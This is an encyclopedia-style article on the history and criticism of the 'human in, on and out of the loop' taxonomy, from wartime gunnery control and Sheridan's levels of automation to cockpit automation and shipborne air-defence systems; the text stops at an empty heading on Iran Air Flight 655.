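# Human in, on and out of the loop: the history and criticism of a taxonomy of human control

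## What the three terms mean

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop are three labels for how a person and a machine share control of an action. They appear mostly in debates about weapons, and since about 2019 they have also appeared in civilian guidelines for artificial intelligence. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete the action until a person commands it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without human input once activated.

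Most published definitions are close to these. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives nearly the same three. A little over two years earlier, the campaigning group Human Rights Watch had put a similar set before a wide public. Although the terms are popular, they do not appear in formal UK or US doctrine, according to Principles into Practice's *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams. The card also lists humans over the loop (broad oversight, little detailed control), beside it (working as the machine's partner) and after it (reviewing the results). Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a person who still has the controls but has lost track of what the machine is doing.

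### Two kinds of loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with the example of a household furnace. Someone sets a thermostat to 65 degrees Fahrenheit, and a sensor measures the temperature of the room. If the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace burns until the room is slightly too warm. The thermostat then shuts the valve, the room cools to a little below 65, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the result of each action (the temperature) becomes an input to the next. A furnace on a timer, burning for twenty minutes an hour whatever the weather, would be an open loop.

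No person is part of that circuit. But someone could take the thermostat's place by reading a thermometer and turning the valve by hand. That person would literally be in the loop, because the control would stop without them. The person who chose 65 degrees and went to work is outside the circuit, even though she set its goal. Much of the later argument about weapons concerns this same difference between operating a system and deciding what it is for.

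Soldiers and lawyers usually have a different loop in mind. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, described a fighter's decision cycle as observe, orient, decide, act, or OODA. Marra and McNeil (2013) assert in *Understanding “the Loop”* that this is the loop people mean when they debate whether drone warfare leaves humans in, on or out of it. Their example is a man called Dave who comes to a boulder on a road. Dave observes the boulder, guesses its height and looks at the ground on either side. He orients himself by working out from this that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, but that there is open ground to its left. He decides to go left rather than turn back, and then acts by walking that way.

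Marra and McNeil next put a robot, Hal, in front of the same boulder, and here the four steps can be separated. Hal may have excellent sensors and a poor program for choosing a route, or the reverse. If the sensors miss the open ground on the left, Hal can't choose it at a later step. Hal's builders might let the robot do all four steps alone, have it stop at any obstacle and call an operator, or let it proceed while an operator holds a veto. So a person can be in the loop at one step and absent from the other three. A person who only decides chooses among options that a machine has already seen, sorted and described.

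Boyd meant something more complicated than four steps in a row. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into the finished diagram, recalls that Boyd first defined the loop on paper in January 1996, in his last work. Boyd never defined it in his 319 earlier slides, and the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of them. According to Richards, the diagram is about how people build up a stock of practices they can carry out intuitively under pressure. Debates about weapons have mostly kept the simple four-step version, which is the one that matters here.

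### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against a target, from detection to effect. The US Department of Defense's targeting doctrine (2018) divides it into six steps: find (detect), fix (identify), track, target (decide), engage (fire) and assess. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) splits the same sequence into 28 smaller functions and matches them to Boyd's four steps.

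| Stage | Doctrine's name | Boyd's step | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find | Observe | Sensors pick up something that may be a target |
| Identify | Fix | Observe | Operators or software establish what it is and exactly where |
| Track | Track | Orient | Sensors follow it; estimates of the time left change |
| Decide | Target | Decide | Staff check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate harm to bystanders, pick a weapon and approve the attack |
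| Fire | Engage | Act | The order goes out and the weapon fires |
| Assess | Assess | Act | Someone checks the effect and may recommend another strike |

Military writers call the sequence a kill chain because a break at any stage can stop the attack. In principle, then, a person at any of the six stages could prevent it. The formal decision to engage comes at the fourth stage, after the first three have produced most of what the decider knows. Bath (2024), however, writing about US Navy air defence, groups the parts of a ship's combat system into detect, control and engage, and "control" covers both identifying the target and deciding to shoot at it.

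The timing is less fixed than the table suggests. For targets that appear briefly, the doctrine recommends deciding as much as possible beforehand, and one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps by itself. The most important judgment may therefore have been made hours before the target appeared.

### One gun, three modes

Imagine a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Its radar detects objects 12 kilometres away. Its computer needs 8 seconds to track and classify an object, and the gun must open fire by the time the object is 3 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 9 kilometres in between in 30 seconds, which leaves the operator 22 seconds after the computer finishes. Her console has a switch with three positions.

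When the gun's switch is set to "approval", the operator's screen shows the track, the word "hostile" and a fire button. The gun fires only if she presses the button, so she is in the loop. When the switch is set to "countdown", the screen shows the same track and word, with a clock and a stop button. The gun fires when the clock reaches zero unless she presses stop, so she is on the loop. When the switch is set to "free", neither button works and the gun fires at whatever the computer classifies as hostile. She is out of the loop, though she may be sitting in the same chair and may have turned the switch herself.

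The radar, the software and the shells are identical in all three positions. Approval and countdown differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under approval the system holds its fire, and under countdown it fires unless she vetoes the shot with the stop button. If she is inattentive, the ship goes undefended under approval, while under countdown the passengers of a misidentified airliner may be killed. The two arrangements are adjacent on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto.

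Pilots know this difference as management by consent versus management by exception. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because they wanted control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. The gun example would suggest the same shift, though the survey recorded questionnaire answers, not observed behaviour. Similarly, operators of Patriot, a US air defence missile system, can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode against ballistic missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this as trading control to the computer.

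Writers also mean different things by a veto. Level 4 of the five-level scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) gives a human "restricted time to veto" a target the program has selected. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted that scale, and their level 4 lets a supervisor override the program's choices and abort the attack. Stopping an attack before it starts is a different ability from breaking one off. The operator of the invented gun, for example, can cut short a burst of fire but cannot call back a shell.

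### Automatic and autonomous

The gun's three modes do not depend on how clever its computer is. Scharre and Horowitz observe that people use "autonomy" for at least three things: the relation between the machine and its human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. On the scale of complexity, an automatic machine responds to its surroundings in a simple, mechanical way, like a toaster or a tripwire. An automated one follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour just by reading the code. Scharre and Horowitz admit that there are no sharp boundaries between these categories.

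A landmine is a very simple weapon, yet humans are entirely out of the loop. They are also out of the loop with a toaster once someone has pushed the lever down, but people don't object to toasters as they do to landmines. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

Marra and McNeil treat automation and autonomy as two ends of one spectrum and place a machine on it by three traits: how rarely it needs an operator, how well it copes with surroundings its designers did not foresee, and how far it may change its own plan to finish the mission. A landmine needs almost no operator but has close to none of the other two traits. It would count as barely autonomous on their spectrum, but fully autonomous to anyone who looks only at the human's role. Writers who use the word in these different senses can therefore seem to contradict each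 other about the same weapon. Military policy has mostly defined autonomy by the human's role.

### Four questions

The position of the switch determines who has to press what. It leaves other questions open, mainly when the human can act, what the human knows, what the human can stop, and who is responsible for the result.

The effect of timing is easiest to see with the gun. Suppose the missile flies at 900 metres per second instead of 300. It then covers the 9 kilometres in 10 seconds, and because the computer still takes 8, the operator has 2 seconds instead of 22. In the countdown position she is on the loop in both cases. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) includes time in its account of the labels. It says that a human in the loop has time to evaluate each recommended action, which suits slow work like planning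 a trajectory, and that a human on the loop makes sense where human decisions may come too late. This is sensible advice for designers, but the labels alone don't convey it, and a navy could still call the operator with two seconds a supervisor.

The textbook with the furnace illustrates the need for information with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the man holding the thermometer under the cold tap to bring it down to 300. They got out just before the explosion. The worker was in the loop, with time to act and access to the controls, but he did not know what the number meant. An operator who sees only a track and the word "hostile" is not much better informed. She is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's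 output despite evidence that it is wrong. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer M.L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators whose job was to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

That result is why Sharkey, who chaired a group of academics working for limits on military robots, rejects plain approval as well as the timed veto. At the top level of his scale, a human deliberates about the target before starting any attack. At the second, a human chooses from a list that the program supplies. At the third, the program picks the target and a human must approve it. All three have a human in the loop, but Sharkey calls the first ideal, the second possibly acceptable and the third unacceptable.

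To have veto power, an operator needs a working stop button, the ability to intervene at the stage of the engagement where the mistake is, and the authority to say no without waiting for someone else's order. Sharkey's conditions for proper control include a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack, awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, ask for informed, conscious decisions; enough information about the target, the weapon and the context; and a weapon that engineers have tested and operators have trained on.

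Neither list settles who is responsible. If the gun is in the countdown position and shoots down an airliner, the blame could fall on the operator who did not press stop, the captain who ordered that position, the engineers who wrote the rule for "hostile", or the officials who bought a gun that allows 2 seconds to stop it. The British government promises that human control of weapons will guarantee accountability for their use, but "control" then has to cover many people, and "on the loop" describes only the operator.

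Critics think the labels hide the answers to these questions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that having a human somewhere in or on the loop reassures people that someone is accountable, and that the concept has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) objects more narrowly that scholars use "human in the loop" for arrangements as different as supervising a system and labelling its training examples. It adds that having a person on the loop is usually necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. Other critics would keep the terms if speakers said which loop they meant. These criticisms don't show that the labels are useless, since the labels still record whether a system goes ahead when the human says nothing. Whether that is enough for a commander, a diplomat or a court depends on what people have used the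 three terms for.

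## 1940s to 2000: control engineering and cockpits

During the Second World War, engineers who designed power-driven guns had to account for a person inside the feedback loop, which the makers of thermostats do not. A motor could swing a heavy gun quickly, but a gunner still had to watch the target, judge how far off the aim was and turn a handle to correct it, so his reaction time affected the whole circuit. Arnold Tustin, an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers in Britain, lectured on the design of gun controls in 1942 and later tried to write the gunner's behaviour as an equation. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, worked on the same question until his death in 1945. In his papers on the "human operator", published after the war, Craik treated a person following a moving target as an engineering system. He thought that such a person makes separate corrections, roughly two a second, rather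 than steering continuously.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why engineers wanted the human in their equations. Suppose the gun points one degree to the left of the target. After a short delay, the gunner swings it to the right at *K* degrees per second. If *e* is the error and *τ* is the delay, the error changes at the rate

*de/dt* = −*K* · *e*(*t* − *τ*)

Each correction is therefore based on an error that is already slightly out of date. The gun settles on the target only if *K* times *τ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a *K* of 4 and a delay of a quarter of a second, the product is 1, and the gun settles after a few swings. If the gunner is tired and his delay doubles, the product is 2, and each swing goes further past the target than the last, even though the gun and the handle are the same.

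By the 1950s this idea appeared in the titles of American military research. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, wrote from the Office of Naval Research that engineers and biological scientists would have to cooperate more closely as machines became more complex. Walston and Warren (1953) wrote an *Analysis of the Human Operator in a Closed-Loop System*. McRuer and Krendel (1957), in *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, looked for a mathematical description of a person who tracks something by eye and corrects it by hand. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, defined a man-machine system as a closed loop containing a machine and an "actively participating human operator". They particularly emphasized the human's ability to adapt, which makes for an unusual control system. A pilot who moves to a more sluggish aircraft soon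 pushes the stick harder, which amounts to changing the gain, *K*.

The phrase itself is harder to date, and any claim about who invented it is probably a guess. Bennett (1957) came close in a conference paper on the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of an airborne navigation computer. The exact words "a human in the loop" were in print by February 1965, in a review that M.J. Pedelty of the American University in Washington wrote for NASA. Pedelty did not explain them, so readers at NASA presumably knew them already. Earlier uses very likely exist in technical reports that few people ever saw. Such reports can be hard to find. One online archive lists Walston and Warren's 33-page report but has neither an abstract nor a copy.

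Histories of the term tend to start late. DiNapoli begins with Pedelty. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that a late-1970s drawing by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. The gunnery work is more than thirty years older than that drawing.

### Pedelty's two kinds of system

Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, sorted control systems into two categories. Systems in the first, such as a furnace, ran as closed loops without a human, and their commands rarely changed. The second category kept a human in the loop because engineers did not yet understand the task well enough to do without a person's judgement.

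In Pedelty's account, automation had advanced by repeating three steps. Engineers got a system working with a human in the loop, found out what the human did to control it, and then built machinery to do the same thing. They could remove the human if the machinery was precise and reliable enough; otherwise the human stayed but had less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which kept an aircraft steady and on its heading while the pilot planned the flight, navigated and looked out for storms and other aircraft.

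Pedelty also reported that the process was hard to finish because the controllers of the time needed every variable spelled out, and it was difficult to get an exact description of what a pilot does. The review concluded with an "unequivocal" no that artificial intelligence was not ready for immediate use in the space sciences. For Pedelty, a human in the loop was someone whom engineers had not yet managed to replace, whereas officials who promise a human in the loop today present the same arrangement as a safeguard.

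### Supervisory control

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three phases of fifteen years. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then built mathematical models of the whole closed loop with the operator inside it, and finally used computers to help operators make and carry out decisions. Sheridan's best-known work, from the last phase, concerns underwater robots. Divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and remote-controlled vehicles with mechanical arms offered a safer way to do their work. But the vehicles were clumsy, the water was often too muddy for their cameras, signals could arrive late, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such varied jobs alone.

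Supervisory control was the compromise. The machine has its own sensors, motors and computer, and works by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over.

In the late 1970s, T.L. Brooks, a student in Sheridan's laboratory, was developing a mechanical arm that shows how this works. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guides the remote hand to the nut and presses a button to record the position. She then enters a short list of instructions: grip, turn half a revolution, pull back slightly. If the pull meets more than a certain force, the nut is still on the bolt, so the hand lets go and the arm repeats the turn. If the pull meets less force, the nut is free and the program ends. Once the instructions are entered, she can run the whole sequence by pressing one button, and interrupt it by pulling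 on her control stick or pressing stop.

While the program ran, the remote hand moved but the operator's control arm stayed where she had left it. When she interrupted the program to take over, the two no longer matched, so the system had to go through a separate "takeover" state to realign them. Much of the later research on pilots concerns a similar mismatch between what the pilot thinks the aircraft is doing and what it is doing.

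Sheridan, in *Automation*, describes the supervisor's work as planning, programming, monitoring, intervening and learning. The wartime gunner did none of these in the same sense, since he was always steering. Supervisory control engineers also distinguished sharing control, where human and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the whole task to the other. A Patriot crew trades control when it switches to automatic mode.

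The three modern labels fit the supervisor badly. She is in the loop while she programs the arm, because nothing happens without her. Once the arm is turning the nut, she is on the loop. If she walks away, she is out of the loop until she comes back, even though the goal and every instruction are still hers.

### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision. Their table took up three pages, and most later writers cite a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table below paraphrases the condensed version, using the invented example of an airliner that has to divert around a storm.

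| Level | What the computer does | The airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all | The pilot studies the weather and picks another airport |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every airport within range |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen lists three airports |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen suggests Denver |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The aircraft turns towards Denver when the pilot presses "accept" |
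| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The aircraft turns after 30 seconds unless the pilot presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The aircraft turns, and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The aircraft turns, and the pilot can look up why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if its program so decides | The aircraft turns, and a message appears only if the program rates the change as important |
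| 10 | Does everything and ignores the human | The aircraft turns, and the pilot's controls have no effect |

At levels 5 and 6 the computer finds the options and selects one in the same way. But if the pilot is busy, asleep or undecided and doesn't respond, the plane stays on course into the storm at level 5 and lands in Denver at level 6. The approval and countdown positions on the ship's gun differ in the same way, and this difference is why critics of loop language such as Baum and Laux still use these two levels.

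The wording of level 6 has changed since 1978. In the original, the computer tells the human what it has selected "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed version allows the human only "a restricted time to veto". Anyone who cites Sheridan and Verplank for a two-second veto is therefore citing something their table did not describe. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that the original table listed each party's functions at every level, such as requesting options and approving an action, and that it listed no function for stopping at level 6.

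The scale measures several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, and levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the human does not respond. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. A pilot at level 7 knows more than one at level 9, but neither can prevent the turn. Of the four questions, the scale therefore covers information first, then veto power, then information again. Timing matters only at level 6, and responsibility does not appear at any level.

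A higher number may not always mean a more powerful machine, either. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe that a computer that supplies the options can also filter them. If the human has no other way to learn the options, a computer at level 3 may already have made most of the decision. They add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, a car that can follow an empty road by itself is fully autonomous if that is its whole task.

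Sheridan and Verplank might have agreed with much of this. The title of their table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Official bodies still adopted them. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other, and proposes two separate scales so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. A modern camera would be an example, since it focuses by itself while the photographer still chooses the picture.

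### Consent and exception

While Sheridan's successors worked on levels of automation, the aviation industry was worrying about accidents. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of guidelines for NASA, begins by observing that automation had clearly improved safety but that a new class of accident had appeared. Crews had flown far fewer sound aircraft into hillsides since 1975, when airliners began to carry devices that warn of approaching ground. In the new accidents, automatic equipment failed without anyone noticing, or worked as designed but in the wrong mode for the situation.

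Some of the trouble came from alarms that had worked well for years. Manufacturers had installed them as a second line of defence, in case a crew missed an item on a checklist, but crews came to rely on them as the first. Billings cites a Northwest flight at Detroit and a Delta flight at Dallas whose crews apparently failed to check that the aircraft was set up properly for take-off. The automatic warnings that should have alerted them also failed.

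Billings proposed "human-centred" automation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) quotes him defining it as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators". His approach included a continuum from a pilot flying by hand to an aircraft operating by itself. Management by consent and management by exception, the cockpit versions of approval and countdown, are two positions on that continuum.

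The MD-11, an airliner then entering service, automatically rearranged its own systems after certain hardware failures. Under management by consent, it would instead have shown the crew the new arrangement and waited for their approval. Under management by exception, it would have announced the change and gone ahead unless they stopped it. Waiting for consent takes time, which is short in an emergency. Management by exception saves that time but relies on the crew having read and understood the announcement.

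Consent and exception closely match Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6, but their table classifies a decision, while Billings wanted to know how each arrangement affects a pilot over hours of flying. Wilson and colleagues note that consent requires the pilot's involvement and hence some level of awareness. That awareness can be incomplete, as the errors of Cummings's Tomahawk operators showed.

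### Four stages

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) broke up the single scale. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split any task into four stages: information acquisition (sensing and recording data), information analysis (combining the data and working out what they imply), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

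The collision-avoidance system on an airliner is a useful example because its four stages are automated to such different degrees. It automatically picks up signals from nearby aircraft, calculates which are on a collision course, and instructs the crew to climb or descend. A pilot normally flies the manoeuvre by hand. The table below compares the system with the invented ship's gun. Only the decision row has numbers, because Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for decisions.

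| Stage | Collision avoidance | Gun on approval | Gun on countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: signals from nearby aircraft | High: radar | High: radar |
| Information analysis | High: predicts a collision | High: labels a track "hostile" | High: labels a track "hostile" |
| Decision selection | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Action implementation | Low: the pilot flies | High: the gun aims and fires | High: the gun aims and fires |

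The airliner and the gun on approval both have a human in the loop. But the pilot has to carry out the instruction, which gives her a few seconds of handling the plane and perhaps of seeing the other aircraft through the window, while the gun's operator only presses a button. In the table, moving the gun's switch from approval to countdown changes one cell in four. An error that enters at the top, such as a radar track with the wrong label, passes through whether the switch is set to approval or countdown.

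Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer who picks a level of automation for each stage also has to ask how the combination affects the operator's workload, skills and awareness. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticised the model because separating the stages shows that the functions differ but not how the people and machines performing them depend on each other. For example, an operator may need to know the computer's confidence level, and the computer may need a signal that the operator is busy with something else.

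### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

The most serious worry about operators was that they might be unable to take over from the machine. Bainbridge (1983) counted this among the ironies of automation. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible, but still expects a person to step in when conditions become abnormal. That person must then do the hardest part of the work with little recent practice.

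A 1985 incident involving a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco strongly supported her point. One engine lost power, and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it could correct almost no further. The captain had full authority over the aircraft throughout, but the crew did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting. When he disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it.

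Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of what is going on, ran a well-known experiment on this problem with Esin Kiris in 1995. Participants did a navigation task under one of five conditions. Some worked without help. For the others, an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or did everything. Then the program failed and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

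Participants who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after the failure. They also had lower situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The loss was mainly in understanding, as they could still report basic facts about the situation but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant. The size of the loss depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency, poorer feedback from the system and fading skills. They thought the most likely explanation was that people process information more passively when they watch a decision being made than when they make it themselves.

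*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) complicated that laboratory result. Thirty people carried out a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with staged failures. While the automation worked, participants did best when the computer carried out the chosen action, but they recovered badly from failures after working this way. They had higher situation awareness and a lighter workload when the computer selected the option. If that is right, choosing from a list may leave a person too busy to look at anything else, and keeping a human in the decision does not always keep her informed.

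Later researchers have doubted whether such findings predict much outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to an article by Kaber, who helped run the 1999 experiment, agree with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems. All three want research to move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. They question how well a level of automation predicts an operator's performance, but the accident record is enough to show that operators sometimes lose track of their machines.

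In slides from 2000, Endsley describes the out-of-the-loop problem as difficulty staying aware of the state of the automation and of the system it controls. One of her cases is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. They would count as in the loop under a weapons treaty, since they chose the descent and typed in the number, but they were out of it by Endsley's definition because they did not know what their aircraft was doing.

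Wilson and colleagues explain the two senses by distinguishing a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, instructions go out and results come back. People who ask a colleague to keep them in the loop mean an information loop, which implies that they will not normally have to act. On this reading, Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about information.

In weapons policy, the same words came to describe authority, so a person can be out of the loop however closely she is watching. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whose view DiNapoli cites, counts even a person who gives the initial order as out of the loop. He would therefore count the commander who switches the ship's gun to "free" as out of the loop, even if the commander understood the situation perfectly. Endsley, by contrast, would count an operator in the countdown position as out of the loop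 if she had stopped following the screen, even with a working stop button in front of her.

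## 1980 to 2009: air defence and armed drones

An early military use of the phrase concerned steering. A "man-in-the-loop" missile had a camera in its nose that sent pictures by radio to an aircraft, where a crew member used them to correct the missile's course until it hit. The US Navy's SLAM, which American crews first fired in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, worked this way for the last part of its flight. The crew member was part of the missile's control circuit, as a wartime gunner was part of his gun's. A "fire-and-forget" missile steers itself after launch, so the pilot who fires it is out of the loop for steering but still in the loop for the decision to attack.

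The phrase "man in the loop" took on a legal use because of landmines. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines covers mines that explode because a person comes near or touches them, but not munitions that a soldier sets off by remote control. In the early 2000s the United States, which had not joined the treaty, was developing Spider for its army. Spider was a set of small munitions linked by radio to a control station, and officials described it as having a man in the loop. Early plans also included a "battlefield override", which would have let the soldier at the station set the munitions to be triggered by the victim. Human Rights Watch objected that Spider could then work as a banned mine. Like the switch on the invented ship's gun, the override determined whether the soldier was in the loop. The munitions exploded only on the soldier's command unless the override was on, in which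 case they were landmines and the soldier was out of the loop.

Some officers doubted that a person could stay in the loop for long. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, argued in 2001 that new weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) quotes him describing the human as already "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity" in case the system malfunctions. Reising and Taylor, introducing a task group's report on uninhabited military vehicles, wrote that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion". The two views are compatible, because a supervisor who acts only when the system malfunctions is in the loop in some fashion. Air defence crews had worked under that kind of arrangement since about 1980.

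### Phalanx, C-RAM, Patriot and Aegis

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says autonomy in lethal weapons is half a century old. Its examples include the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot missile systems, which can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot.

Phalanx closely resembles the invented gun. The US Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles, and its six-barrelled guns fire 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the Navy's description, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks for a kill by itself. In manual mode, it fires only after the operator presses a button. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it with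 a "hold fire" control. The criteria are things like speed and direction, so the wrong object can meet them. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse Iraqi missiles. A few rounds hit the Missouri.

C-RAM is a land version of Phalanx that the US Army took to its bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Twenty-two of these systems reportedly made more than 100 interceptions and gave troops more than 2,000 warnings. Accounts of the operator's job conflict. According to one Army publication, an operator certifies each target, which sounds like approval. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, wrote that the operator has only veto power and half a second to use it. In his view, people make their part of the decision mainly when they program the machine. The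 half second is probably a rough figure, since the time depends on how far away the rocket is when the radar finds it. But if it is anywhere near right, the operator would have no time to investigate the target under either arrangement, and the difference between approval and veto would mostly be what happens when she does nothing.

Patriot has a radar, several launchers and a small crew in a control station. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded signals to aircraft, and friendly ones should reply with the right code. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the crew stops it. A crew can use semi-automatic mode for aircraft and automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which give them much less time and have nobody on board. With these settings,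 the human's place in the loop depends on how the computer classifies the target. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the system will launch unless the crew stops it.

Aegis, which the Navy introduced on its cruisers in the 1980s, connects a powerful radar to a ship's missiles and guns. Singer lists four modes for the system and says people can override it in all of them.

| System and mode | What the machine does | What the crew does | Usual label |
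|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Finds and tracks the target | Presses the button to fire | In the loop |
| Phalanx, automatic | Also fires | Can hold fire | On the loop |
| C-RAM, Army account | Detects and tracks the rocket | Certifies the target | In the loop |
| C-RAM, Singer's account | Also fires | Can veto within about half a second | On the loop |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Tracks and classifies | Orders the launch | In the loop |
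| Patriot, automatic | Also launches | Can stop the launch | On the loop |
| Aegis, Semi-Automatic | Works with the crew on when and at what to shoot | Authorises the shot | In the loop |
| Aegis, Automatic Special | Decides how to carry out the crew's priorities | Sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters | On the loop |
| Aegis, Automatic | Works without the crew | Receives the data | On the loop |
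| Aegis, Casualty | Does whatever it calculates will protect the ship | Can override | On the loop |

The label obscures how much human control varies across the last three rows. A commander who tells the system to destroy bombers first has made a real choice about the battle, while a sailor in Casualty mode may have nothing to do except switch the system off.

### How speed uses up the human's time

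Here is an invented example with simpler figures than those of any real ship. A missile approaches at 300 metres per second. The radar detects it at 6 kilometres, and the defenders have to hit it by the time it is 1.5 kilometres away. The missile takes 15 seconds to cover the 4.5 kilometres in between. Tracking and firing take the machine 9 seconds, so the human has 6. In general,

time for the human = (detection distance − last safe distance) ÷ missile speed − machine time

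A missile flying at 600 metres per second would cover the same 4.5 kilometres in 7.5 seconds. The machine would still need 9 seconds, so the human would have no time.

| Missile speed | Time available | Left for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 400 m/s | 11.25 seconds | 2.25 seconds |
| 474 m/s | 9.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 500 m/s | 9 seconds | None |
| 600 m/s | 7.5 seconds | None, and the machine is 1.5 seconds late |

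A missile flying at about 474 metres per second would leave the human Singer's half second. That is a twelfth of the time the first missile allows, though this one is only 58 per cent faster. At 500 metres per second, a crew in approval mode would always be too late, because any time spent thinking delays the shot. A crew in automatic mode would have no time to press the stop button. The commander's last useful decision would be whether to turn on automatic mode before the missile appeared. If two of the slower missiles arrived together, the crew would have to deal with both in the same 6 seconds.

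Better equipment can also give the operator more time. A radar that detected the faster missile at 10.5 kilometres would restore her 6 seconds. With the old radar, a machine that needed 1.5 seconds instead of 9 would do the same. So automation doesn't always leave the human too little time, and a designer could in principle let the operator use the time a faster computer saves. The formula also slightly understates her time, because it assumes that she starts thinking only when the machine has finished tracking. In a real control room she could start earlier if the screen showed her useful information.

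### Iran Air Flight 655

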